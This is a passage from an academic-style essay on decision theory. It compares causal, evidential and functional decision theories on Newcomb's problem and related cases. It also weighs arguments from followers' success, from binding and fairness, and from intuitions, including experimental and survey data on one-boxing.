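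Charlow, in *Decision Theory: Yes! Truth Conditions: No!*, argues that an account of what "ought" means should be neutral on every normative question. Charlow concludes that the account should describe what it is for someone to accept an "ought" sentence, which depends on that person's view about what to do, rather than try to state when the sentence is true. Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, again defends this form of expressivism as a way out of the paradoxes that neutrality between decision theories creates.

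Carr and Charlow disagree about much, but on both their views the meaning of "ought" doesn't settle the dispute between causal and updateless theorists. Someone who says "the best policy requires her to leave the $1,000, but she shouldn't" is not misusing English, and neither is someone who says that she should leave it because the best policy requires it.

### Whether the disagreement remains

Suppose the agent at the full box says that she should take both boxes, and a friend beside her replies, "No, you should leave the small one." They see the same boxes, know the same things about the predictor, and agree on the value of each policy and on which acts are open to her. The friend still seems to contradict her, much as the adviser seemed to contradict us in the miners case. The adviser had information that we lacked, but the agent and her friend have the same information, so the friend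 can't resolve the disagreement by telling her something she doesn't know.

One could distinguish two senses of "should", one for acts judged directly and one for acts judged by the policies they belong to. This would remove the conflict for people who only wanted to say that leaving the $1,000 is part of an excellent policy. But the agent can't both take the $1,000 and leave it. If we tell her that she should take it in one sense and leave it in the other, she will reasonably ask which sense to act on.

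Perhaps there are standards for acts and standards for policies, and no further fact about which should govern the agent's choice. That would end the dispute, but the causal theorist could no longer say that leaving the money is a mistake without adding "by the standard for acts", and the updateless theorist would need a similar qualification. Most theorists on both sides mean to say what the agent should actually do. They therefore need a reason to rank her acts by one standard rather than the other, and the meaning of "should" doesn't supply one.

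## Testing decision theories by how well their followers do

One reason to prefer a standard would be that people who follow it do better than people who don't. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Everyone can foresee this, including followers of causal decision theory (CDT). In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis describes how one-boxers taunt two-boxers like him by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) calls this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory (EDT) over CDT.

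Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He writes that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes this point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who observed that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money is in place before they choose and their choice doesn't cause it.

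### Can a predictor reward irrationality?

The reply would be stronger if one-boxers had to accept it too. Lewis therefore asks whether a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turned out to be. He regretfully concludes that his argument for this fails.

Suppose the predictor instead leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. If it is taking both, then taking both is strong evidence of a million and brings an extra $1,000, so EDT recommends that. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. But then taking both is better by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank them equally. Nobody could set up this problem, because every possibility leads to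 a contradiction. If the predictor convincingly announces that he will reward a choice, that choice becomes rational by EDT's standard.

Lewis calls the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. Meacham also finds the standard reply unsatisfying, because it shows only that the causal theorist's position is consistent. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate over CDT.

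However, Lewis's proof assumes that the agent doesn't know whether the million is there. If she can look into both boxes first, her choice gives her no further evidence about what they contain, so EDT recommends taking the extra $1,000. A predictor can then reward people for a choice that EDT counts as irrational. Gibbard and Harper used a case like this to direct the taunt at EDT. According to Meacham, they imagined a predictor who fills the large box if he expects the agent to take only that box. Followers of both theories tend to get $1,000, while people who take only the large box whatever they see tend to get $1,000,000.

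### Comparing people with the same opportunities

Lewis's remark that two-boxers had no million to take suggests comparing only people who face the same boxes. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer both face a full box, or both face an empty one, the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer on average only because they face full boxes more often.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a related idea through a debate between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than she would have gotten by taking one box, even if she ends up with very little.

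Ian Wells argued in 2019 that there is a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having had the same opportunities for money. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that his example can be made into four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

It is also debatable whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to be rich. Arif Ahmed connects this question to a kind of example devised by Harry Frankfurt. In one such example, a man votes for a candidate of his own accord, while a bystander stands ready to manipulate his brain if he shows any sign of choosing the other candidate. Many people think this man had no opportunity to vote differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who defends two-boxers on the ground that they lacked the opportunity to get rich must also accept that certain opportunities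 exist in Frankfurt's examples. The defence therefore depends on a disputed view about free will.

### Cases where evidential bettors lose

Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on one team in each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
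|---|---|---|
| bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and over ten bets she expects to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. According to Meacham, a follower of CDT ignores the announcement because it carries no information that is causally relevant to the game. She always bets on the Yankees and expects to finish $7 up.

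*Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* objects that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that undermines it as an argument against EDT. The causal bettor's behaviour is certainly less straightforward than it looks. Suppose she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, so by the causal formula she should switch to them. But if she expects to switch, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. To gain the full $7, she has to keep using the original 90%.

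The evidential bettor goes wrong by treating the announcement as fixed when it depends partly on how she bets. Someone who always backs the Yankees is told before 90% of her bets that she will win, compared with 10% for someone who always backs the Red Sox. An updateless version of EDT compares these two policies and chooses the Yankees. Arntzenius's case therefore counts against EDT only if its followers update before they choose.

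A blackmail case by Soares and Fallenstein makes the same point without the difficulty for CDT. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether this is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. When she reads the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying won't affect the termites.

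Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Followers of EDT get the letter and pay $1,000 whenever their houses are sound, so their expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Followers of CDT get it only when they have termites, and they never pay, so their expected loss is $10,000. If EDT's supporters can argue against two-boxing by pointing out that two-boxers end up poorer, CDT's supporters can use the same argument here, because followers of EDT lose $990 more on average.

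In *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds another case, with a sequence of choices, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks the argument from riches shows little, because for almost any pair of theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Adding up winnings across cases won't settle the matter either, because the stakes are just whatever the problems' inventors chose. The gap between EDT and CDT is $14 in the ten baseball games and $979,000 in Newcomb's problem.

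### Agents who can bind themselves

One might excuse some of these losses because the agent had no way to commit herself. If the evidential bettor could bind herself before hearing any announcements, she would commit to backing the Yankees. Meacham finds a general principle behind this thought in an article by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this principle, which he calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

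Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way against a case in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of apple. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and God expels her from Eden. She ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

If Satan also let her bind herself at each offer, standard theory would allow her to commit to a finite number of pieces. According to the Binding Principle, her expulsion shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that the theory is wrong.

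The principle helps EDT more than CDT. Before she looks into the boxes, a follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to leaving the $1,000, and before she hears a prediction, she will commit to backing the Yankees. So the principle excuses her losses in both cases. But suppose that in ordinary Newcomb the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born. Then a follower of CDT never has a reason to bind herself to taking one box. She still ends up with $1,000, and she can't blame this on being unable to bind herself.

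One could try to construct a matching problem for EDT by building the contents of the boxes into the agent's earliest probabilities, so that she could never bind herself without knowing them. Meacham answers that she would then never expect one-boxing to make her rich. On his account, the taunt counts against a theory only if its follower can foresee that another choice would leave her richer and still won't make it.

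### Meacham's argument against the principle

The simplest form of the Binding Principle excuses too much. Meacham credits Elga with a counterexample, a theory on which agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. All its terrible advice goes to agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it on those grounds. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options.

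His main argument compares binding to choosing at random. In a story Gibbard and Harper used, a man learns that he has an appointment with Death tomorrow. Death wrote down the city weeks ago, after reliably predicting whether the man would be in Damascus or Aleppo. Any evidence that the man will go to Aleppo is therefore evidence that he would survive in Damascus, and vice versa. As soon as he decides on one city, CDT recommends the other. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall. A follower of CDT turns back whenever he becomes confident of where he is going, and wastes four hours in the desert.

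The instability disappears if the man has a randomising device whose results Death can't predict. He can then let it choose the city and have a 50% chance of surviving. Choosing to let chance select one's act is called a mixed act. A defender of CDT might therefore propose that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't choose mixed acts.

Meacham thinks this is implausible because adding the device creates a different problem, in which the man has new options and Death can no longer predict everything he does. CDT's success there does not make it any better in the original problem. Omniscience would also be useful, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it. Meacham argues that the Binding Principle fails for the same reason, since giving Eve the option to bind herself also changes the problem.

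He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help EDT or CDT, because other theories do avoid the bad results they lead to. Meacham's own cohesive decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to bind herself to do, allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces.

Binding and mixed acts aren't exactly comparable, but the main difference supports Meacham. Without a device that Death can't predict, the man will almost certainly die whatever theory he follows. Eve can stay in Eden without any device, because she is able to refuse the piece she is offered each time. Her inability to bind herself is therefore a weaker excuse than the man's lack of such a device.

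A defender of EDT or CDT can still reply without mentioning binding. Refusing the 101st piece keeps Eve in Eden only if she also refuses nearly all the later ones, and she can do nothing now to ensure that. Given what she will do at the other offers, she can't make herself better off by choosing differently at any single one. Meacham's argument defeats the Binding Principle, but not someone who evaluates only single acts and denies that anybody should be held responsible for the whole sequence.

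It is also easy to find theories that avoid a particular disaster. For example, a rule of never accepting fruit would keep Eve in Eden. Meacham therefore treats the bad results as only one consideration against standard theory, which he grants might still be the most plausible theory overall.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best in every possible problem, since a mind reader could pay people for following EDT or punish them for following functional decision theory (FDT). But they claim that FDT appears to do best in all "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor rewards people for taking one box, whatever their reasons.

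Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't define fairness precisely, and one of their own examples shows why. Suppose a referee keeps a copy of an FDT follower and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on how people behave, but it seems unfair to the FDT follower, who always has to pay it while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a CDT follower who faces a copy of himself, but they have no general method for finding such counterparts.

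*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that winning in a class of problems is weak support for a theory if nobody can say what the class is or why it matters. MacAskill, its author, also thinks that the claim that FDT gets more utility begs the question in the classic cases, because each theory does best by its own way of calculating expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, for example, supporters of CDT calculate it causally and conclude that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

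He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of how well a theory's followers do in their paper. Sometimes they use the utility that followers achieve, sometimes the average utility if a follower faces the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes a follower's expected utility, without specifying which probabilities to use. They also count how well a follower would do in possible worlds other than her own.

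Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory one would want one's daughter to follow, and MacAskill answers that it depends on the world and on what the parent knows. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and the predictor, now long dead, has already filled the boxes. If her father doesn't know what they contain, he should hope she follows EDT or FDT, because that would be evidence that the opaque box holds the million. If he has seen inside it, he should hope she takes both boxes, whether or not the million is there. And if people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he should hope she follows some other theory.

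Abram Demski replies that the theories aren't in symmetrical positions, because CDT and EDT often favour adopting a different theory even by their own measures. He also suggests representing problems as single-player game trees, so that we don't need to define fairness. In such a tree, a predictor's simulation is another point at which the same policy applies. The tree can't reward a player for following a particular theory, because the payoffs depend only on which branches the player takes.

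### The smoking lesion and calibration

Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition also requires accurate beliefs, and Demski's idea of calibration makes this requirement precise. On his designer's definition, a decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a record of what happens. It may use the procedure several times, but it can't inspect how the procedure works. This excludes a mind reader who pays people for believing in EDT. Excluding one who pays people for what they would do in some other problem requires an additional rule.

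His main example is an old counterexample to EDT in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, so CDT recommends it to anyone who enjoys it. At least on a simple reading, EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, 90% of those who have it smoke, and 10% of those who don't have it smoke. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. If everyone followed CDT instead, they would all smoke, and only half of them would have the lesion. A CDT follower who believes that a smoker has a 90% chance of having the lesion is therefore mistaken about the people who decide as she does, so the problem isn't calibrated for CDT.

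EDT faces a similar problem. If everyone follows it and abstains, half the non-smokers have the lesion, not 10%. The proportion of smokers with the lesion is undefined, because there are no smokers. As one remedy, Demski considers assuming that every agent occasionally smokes by accident. If people with and without the lesion are equally likely to do so, half of these accidental smokers will have the lesion. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking too. The old counterexample relies on giving EDT's followers statistics about people who don't follow EDT.

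But accurate beliefs don't guarantee that EDT does well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. If she nearly always takes $1, taking $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so by EDT taking $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and she keeps taking $1. If she nearly always takes $100, taking $1 is the sign of a ray, so she keeps taking $100. Her beliefs are calibrated in both cases, but she gets $99 more in the second. To score EDT in this problem, one has to specify how its follower came to have her beliefs as well as whether they are accurate.

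### Two versions of calibration

Demski distinguishes two ways an agent's beliefs can match what happens. The first, observation calibration, requires that whenever the problem uses the agent's procedure, her probabilities equal the true probabilities given what she observes. The second, subjective-state calibration, requires her probabilities to be right across all the occasions on which she has them, including those a predictor only imagines.

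The difference matters in transparent Newcomb. To make his forecast, the predictor imagines the agent looking at a full box. Suppose she would take both boxes. When she really sees a full box, her belief that it is full is true, so it passes the first test. But she usually has this belief only in the predictor's imagination, and the real box is usually empty, so the belief fails the second test. To pass it, she must believe only that she sees what looks like a full box, and that she may be part of the predictor's forecast.

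With observation calibration, updating theories recommend taking both boxes and their followers average about $11,000, while followers of the best policy average $990,010. Updateless theories do best because they pick the policy with the highest average. Subjective-state calibration gives updating theories the information they need to match the best policy. A follower of CDT then knows that she may be imaginary. If she cares about the real person's money, she leaves the $1,000, because her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box.

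Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. The other version needs a rule for weighing imaginary occasions against real ones, which raises the same disputes about self-locating belief as the absent-minded driver. It also counts a problem as changed if the predictor imagines the agent once more and does nothing about it. These complaints are reasonable, but Demski admits that the two versions may cover the same problems. A causal theorist can also say that observation calibration tests her theory unfairly, because it hides from her followers that they might be imaginary.

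### Imposing a theory on everyone

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes to score theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow one of them, perhaps through education or regulation. A theory d's score is E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if they all followed d.

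Sjölander's main results assume that people have correct beliefs about whatever they should maximise according to their theory, and that the theory someone follows affects her utility only through her acts. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as any theory, such as EDT, that recommends the same act to everyone. This is because if everyone does the same thing, the score depends only on the average effect of doing it, and Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect.

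By this measure, the best theory is one he introduces, personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise her own utility instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking would be better for 70% of people and worse for the other 30%, with a good result worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, whereas under personal decision theory only the 70% who benefit smoke and the average is 1.

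This second result is weaker evidence about how to choose under uncertainty than it may seem. A follower of personal decision theory with correct beliefs knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, including whether smoking would harm her. Followers of CDT and EDT have to rely on population averages. Anyone who does what she knows is best for her will do at least as well as someone who follows an average. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers already take CDT to be about the individual agent. If so, his result shows the value of better information but leaves open which theory is best when people have the same information.

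His comparison between CDT and EDT has a problem that Demski's work makes clear. The comparison assumes that followers of EDT have correct beliefs about how smokers and non-smokers fare in the existing population. Once the policy-maker makes everyone follow EDT, nobody smokes and those beliefs are out of date. EDT therefore scores low partly because its followers use statistics that don't apply to them.

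In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander's second assumption can fail, because the predictor may respond to the theory an agent follows. Let Δ be the probability that he predicts two boxes if everyone follows CDT, minus the probability that he does so if everyone follows EDT. CDT's followers gain the $1,000 for certain but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor can detect which theory people follow and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 higher. If he looks at something the policy-maker can't affect, such as a gene, Δ is zero and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

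A theory that recommends choosing at random may do better than either. Suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations of each person and predicts two boxes only if both simulations take two. If everyone takes both boxes with probability p, their average payoff is $1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − p²). This is highest at p = 0.0005, where it is 25 cents more than the payoff from always taking one box.

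Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also makes the answer depend on how the predictor works, but concludes that CDT is right in every version. A realistic predictor could use statistical patterns to do somewhat better than chance. If he is right 51% of the time, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers average $491,000, but Neal thinks the case for taking both boxes is clear once the mechanism is understood. Near-perfect prediction, he argues, would require simulating people's thoughts. According to CDT, someone who might be the simulation should take one box, so CDT's followers would get rich in that case too. If so, they no longer do worse in the most extreme cases, but at 51% one-boxers are still $19,000 richer on average, and it remains disputed whether that counts against CDT.

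### Is any measure neutral?

A measure of success must specify what stays the same when one compares two theories. Suppose half the people who face Newcomb's problem follow EDT and half follow CDT, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about each group. The table shows one-boxers' average advantage over two-boxers on three measures.

| What one compares | The predictor detects the theory itself | The predictor checks a gene that determines the theory |
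|---|---|---|
| people who already follow each theory | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| what would happen if everyone followed each theory | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| people who face the same boxes | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The first measure treats following a theory as evidence about the boxes, as EDT does with acts. The second counts only what adopting the theory would cause, as CDT does with acts. Sjölander's score is a measure of the second kind, so an evidential theorist has no reason to accept it when the predictor checks a gene, even though it applies to all theories in the same way. The third measure holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as two-boxers do when they argue for taking both boxes. Each side can therefore choose a measure by which its followers do best.

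Success can still be informative when the different ways of measuring it agree. In the termite letter case, people who pay are $990 worse off on average than people who refuse. The gap is the same between a policy-maker making everyone follow a rule of paying and making everyone follow a rule of refusing. Among people with sound houses, those with a policy of paying are $1,000 worse off than those with a policy of refusing, and among people with termites they are no better off. Only EDT's calculation after the agent has read the letter favours paying. An updateless follower of EDT refuses, because she compares the two policies by the probabilities she had before any letter came.

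When the agent sees a full box in transparent Newcomb, the two measures of success favor different choices. People whose policy is to leave the $1,000 behind are far richer on average, but among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Someone who appeals to success still has to say whether the agent should compare herself with everyone who faces the problem or only with those who see a full box.

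## Testing decision theories against intuitions about cases

People often choose between these comparisons by starting from an intuition about what the agent should do. Those who are sure she should leave the $1,000 compare her with everyone who faces the problem, while those who are sure she should take it compare her with the others who see a full box. It therefore matters how much evidence such intuitions provide.

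### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually weigh intuitions by a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with some general principles and some judgements about particular cases, look for conflicts between them, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree.

Suppose someone starts with the principle that an act is worth choosing if learning that they had done it would be good news. The case of the parasite and the kitten counts against this, so they try the principle that only an act's effects count. But that principle implies that psychological twins should defect against each other, which also seems wrong. FDT gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but not in Bomb. At each step, they could instead keep the principle and give up the judgement about the case. Two people who share all these intuitions can therefore end up with different theories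 if they are most confident in different intuitions.

Both sides appeal to intuitions about cases. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT and CDT largely because of their verdicts on cases. Meacham recommends cohesive decision theory because he finds its prescriptions intuitively correct. Critics of FDT rely on Bomb, and Schwarz adds another case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells the man to have the child, because if it recommended against this, he would probably not have been born. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the man already exists.

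Schwarz also points out that the standard theories have support besides cases. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences, and he would like to see one for FDT. These theorems are a good reason to take expected utility seriously, but it is less clear that they support the standard theories over Meacham's, which also maximises expected utility.

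### Whether a verdict can be a reason

The essay *how to not do decision theory backwards* argues that reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to verdicts. Judging that one should cooperate with one's twin means judging that the reasons for cooperating outweigh the reasons against it, so the verdict can't be a further reason for cooperating, or for a theory that recommends it. The essay compares someone who treats the verdict as a further reason to a gambler who can't work out the odds of a dice game but assigns a high probability to winning because he feels strongly that he should play.

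On this view, intuitions about cases are useful only for finding reasons, which one must then assess separately. In the twins case, for example, a possible reason to cooperate is that the other twin will cooperate if and only if one does. Someone who accepts that reason should also ask whether it amounts to choosing an act for its news value, which seemed wrong in the parasite case. The essay criticizes many supporters of FDT for instead starting from the verdict and then adopting whatever view of themselves would justify it, such as that they are algorithms.

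One might reply that a strong intuition can reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. The essay answers that the intuition is then a prediction about what further thought would reveal, and such a prediction needs a track record to be credible. A chess master has tested her sense of a bad move in thousands of games, but nobody has had comparable feedback on Newcomblike problems.

This is a good argument against relying on a bare verdict, but most people in this dispute can give reasons for theirs. Someone who refuses the bomb can say that taking it would certainly burn her and that she could avoid this for $100. Someone who leaves the $1,000 can say that people who do so nearly always get a million dollars. Both reasons are attractive on their own, and it is hard to weigh them without looking at what they imply. For instance, MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs seems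 obvious until one notices that it implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money, and it would be odd to ignore that when assessing the principle.

### What people choose in experiments

If intuitions about cases are evidence, it helps to know how widely people share them and what changes them. Most of the data concern the ordinary Newcomb problem with a closed box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reports two new experiments and reviews three earlier studies: a 1974 poll of *Scientific American* readers, a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson, and an experiment in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992).

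| People | Version of the problem | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 652 magazine readers | came with an argument for each choice | 74% |
| 19 in MacCrimmon and Larsson's experiment | left it unclear whether the choice could affect the prediction | 89% |
| 40 in Shafir and Tversky's experiment | a computer program predicts from a database of earlier choices | 65% |
| 99 in Greene and colleagues' first experiment | a machine predicts by an unexplained method | 85% |
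| 92 in Greene and colleagues' second experiment | a machine predicts from information it collected beforehand | 34% |

Shafir and Tversky explain one-boxing as a failure to think through each possibility in turn. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated more often when they didn't know what the other player had done than when they knew. Shafir and Tversky suggest that these people were engaged in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence something already settled, without believing that it could. But EDT recommends a similar pattern in Newcomb's problem, which is to take one box when the contents are hidden and both when they are visible. Calling the pattern a mistake therefore assumes that EDT is wrong.

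The drop from 85% to 34% between Greene and colleagues' experiments is striking because the experiments differed so little. In both, a game show offers a contestant $1,000, and a machine has sent $1,000,000 to her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse the $1,000. The second experiment added a sentence stating that the machine gathers its information before the show. It also had four comprehension questions instead of two, so participants had to consider what would happen if the machine was wrong. The researchers recruited participants for the second experiment from a different website.

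Greene and colleagues think the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also described how the program worked and still found that most participants chose one box. They suggest that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and stop when reminded that their choice can't affect whether the money is there. That is plausible, but the extra questions may also have drawn attention to errors that the machine had never made in two million predictions. Because three things changed at once, the experiments can't settle this. The researchers also excluded about 71% of participants each time, mostly for failing checks, so the harder questions may have changed who remained in the sample as well as changing minds.

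Their results also bear on the view that a two-boxer can admire the one-boxer's character. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, holds that one should take both boxes but would be glad to learn that one had taken only one. Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Some may have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had just given. Still, the results show little sign that ordinary two-boxers distinguish between the best act and the best news.

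### A paid version with smaller stakes

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, paid people for their choices. They told participants that one box held $1 and that the other held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box. They didn't say how accurate the system was, and it made no actual predictions. In the first study, 41% of 100 people took only that box, compared with 26% of another 100 who believed that a random wheel had determined its contents. In a second study with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI system and 15% with a random device.

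These results don't show that two in five people follow EDT. If the system is right with probability q, the EDT formula values one-boxing at 3q dollars and two-boxing at 1 + 3(1 − q), so EDT recommends one box only if q is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the system's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes one-boxing worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. The averages may hide some one-boxers who thought the system was much more accurate, but many people seem to have chosen one box when neither formula favoured it. No standard theory recommends giving up a dollar when a random device fills the box, yet between 15% and 26% of participants gave it up. Some of the one-boxing in the other experiments may also be due to inattention or confusion.

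Naito and Shirado then had 201 people play five rounds and see the result after each. For some of them, the system always predicted two boxes, so the second box was always empty. In the last round, 30.6% still chose it alone.

### Philosophers' answers

Philosophical training doesn't produce agreement about Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of those who answered the Newcomb question favoured two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer. In 2009, the figures were 31.4% and 21.3%. The increases don't show that more philosophers had made up their minds, because the 2020 survey covered a wider group and its percentages exclude anyone who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, that was 714 of the 1,785 respondents. Including them lowers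 the 2020 shares to about 23% and 19%. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments across the two surveys, Newcomb's problem was not among the ten largest shifts, the smallest of which was 3.1 points.

This division is a reason not to call either answer obvious. It doesn't show that there is no correct answer, and a lead of eight points is hardly evidence for two-boxing. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers' opinions converge on the truth. Only 48 respondents named decision theory as a specialty, so the totals mostly reflect what other philosophers think. The survey also didn't ask about open boxes, hitchhikers or bombs. EDT, FDT and updateless CDT all recommend one-boxing in the ordinary problem, so even if every respondent had favored it, we couldn't infer whether the best policy determines the right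 act.

Expertise can also bring intuitions into line with a theory. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he considers problematic, and suspects that Arif Ahmed could say the same about EDT. Each may have chosen the theory that fits his intuitions, or his theory may have changed his intuitions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral scenarios affected their judgements about as much as it did other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The scenarios were not about decision theory, but the finding makes it harder to assume that experts' intuitions are more stable than other people's.

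Philosophers disagree about how useful intuitions are. In the PhilPeople results, 49% counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29% rejected it.

### Reasons to distrust the cases

Many of these cases stipulate probabilities that nobody has experience with. The predictor in Bomb is wrong once in 10²⁴ predictions. A predictor that had made one prediction every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10¹⁸, so nobody could have checked that error rate. A reader may say she accepts the stipulation and still doubt it when she imagines the bomb in front of her.

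A very small doubt about the predictor's reliability would change which policy is best. Suppose death is as bad as losing $10 million, and the reader gives probability f to the predictor being no better than a coin toss. Then a policy of taking Left loses about f/2 × $10,000,000 in expectation, while a policy of taking Right loses about $100. Right is the better policy if f is above about 1 in 50,000. So a reader who would take Right may be correctly judging the best policy for the case as she imagines it, which isn't quite the case MacAskill described.

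Readers can also bring in assumptions about causation. Greene and colleagues discuss Dilip Ninan's argument that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give some small probability to her choice affecting what is in the box. With the usual stakes, CDT then recommends taking one box if that probability is above 0.1%. With Naito and Shirado's $1 and $3, the probability would have to be above a third. If people take one box because they think their choice might affect its contents, we would expect them to do so less often when the larger prize is only a few times the smaller one. Changing only the stakes would test this, but none of the experiments described here did that.

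Doubts about which theory is right could have the same effect. The forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that someone with only modest confidence in one-boxing might still one-box, because being right could be worth $1 million and being wrong costs $1,000. Her answer to "What would you do?" would then be a poor guide to which choice she considers rational.

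Some judgements about policies may actually be moral judgements, as with the hitchhiker's promise. Social expectations may matter in other cases too. When Naito and Shirado gave 303 people everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, 36.6% of choices corresponded to one-boxing when a human expert made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI system did, and 10.6% when nobody did. Some participants considered experts a more appropriate source of predictions, but appropriateness doesn't affect any of the formulas unless it changes how accurate the predictions are.

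The 2020 survey provides a weaker hint. According to comments on *2020 philpapers survey results*, virtue ethicists, who judge acts largely by the character they express, favoured one box by 112 to 100, although philosophers overall favoured two. One commenter suggests that virtue ethicists are asking what kind of person to be, but another explanation in the comments is that they have weaker ties to the part of philosophy where two-boxing is popular.

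### Why odd cases still matter

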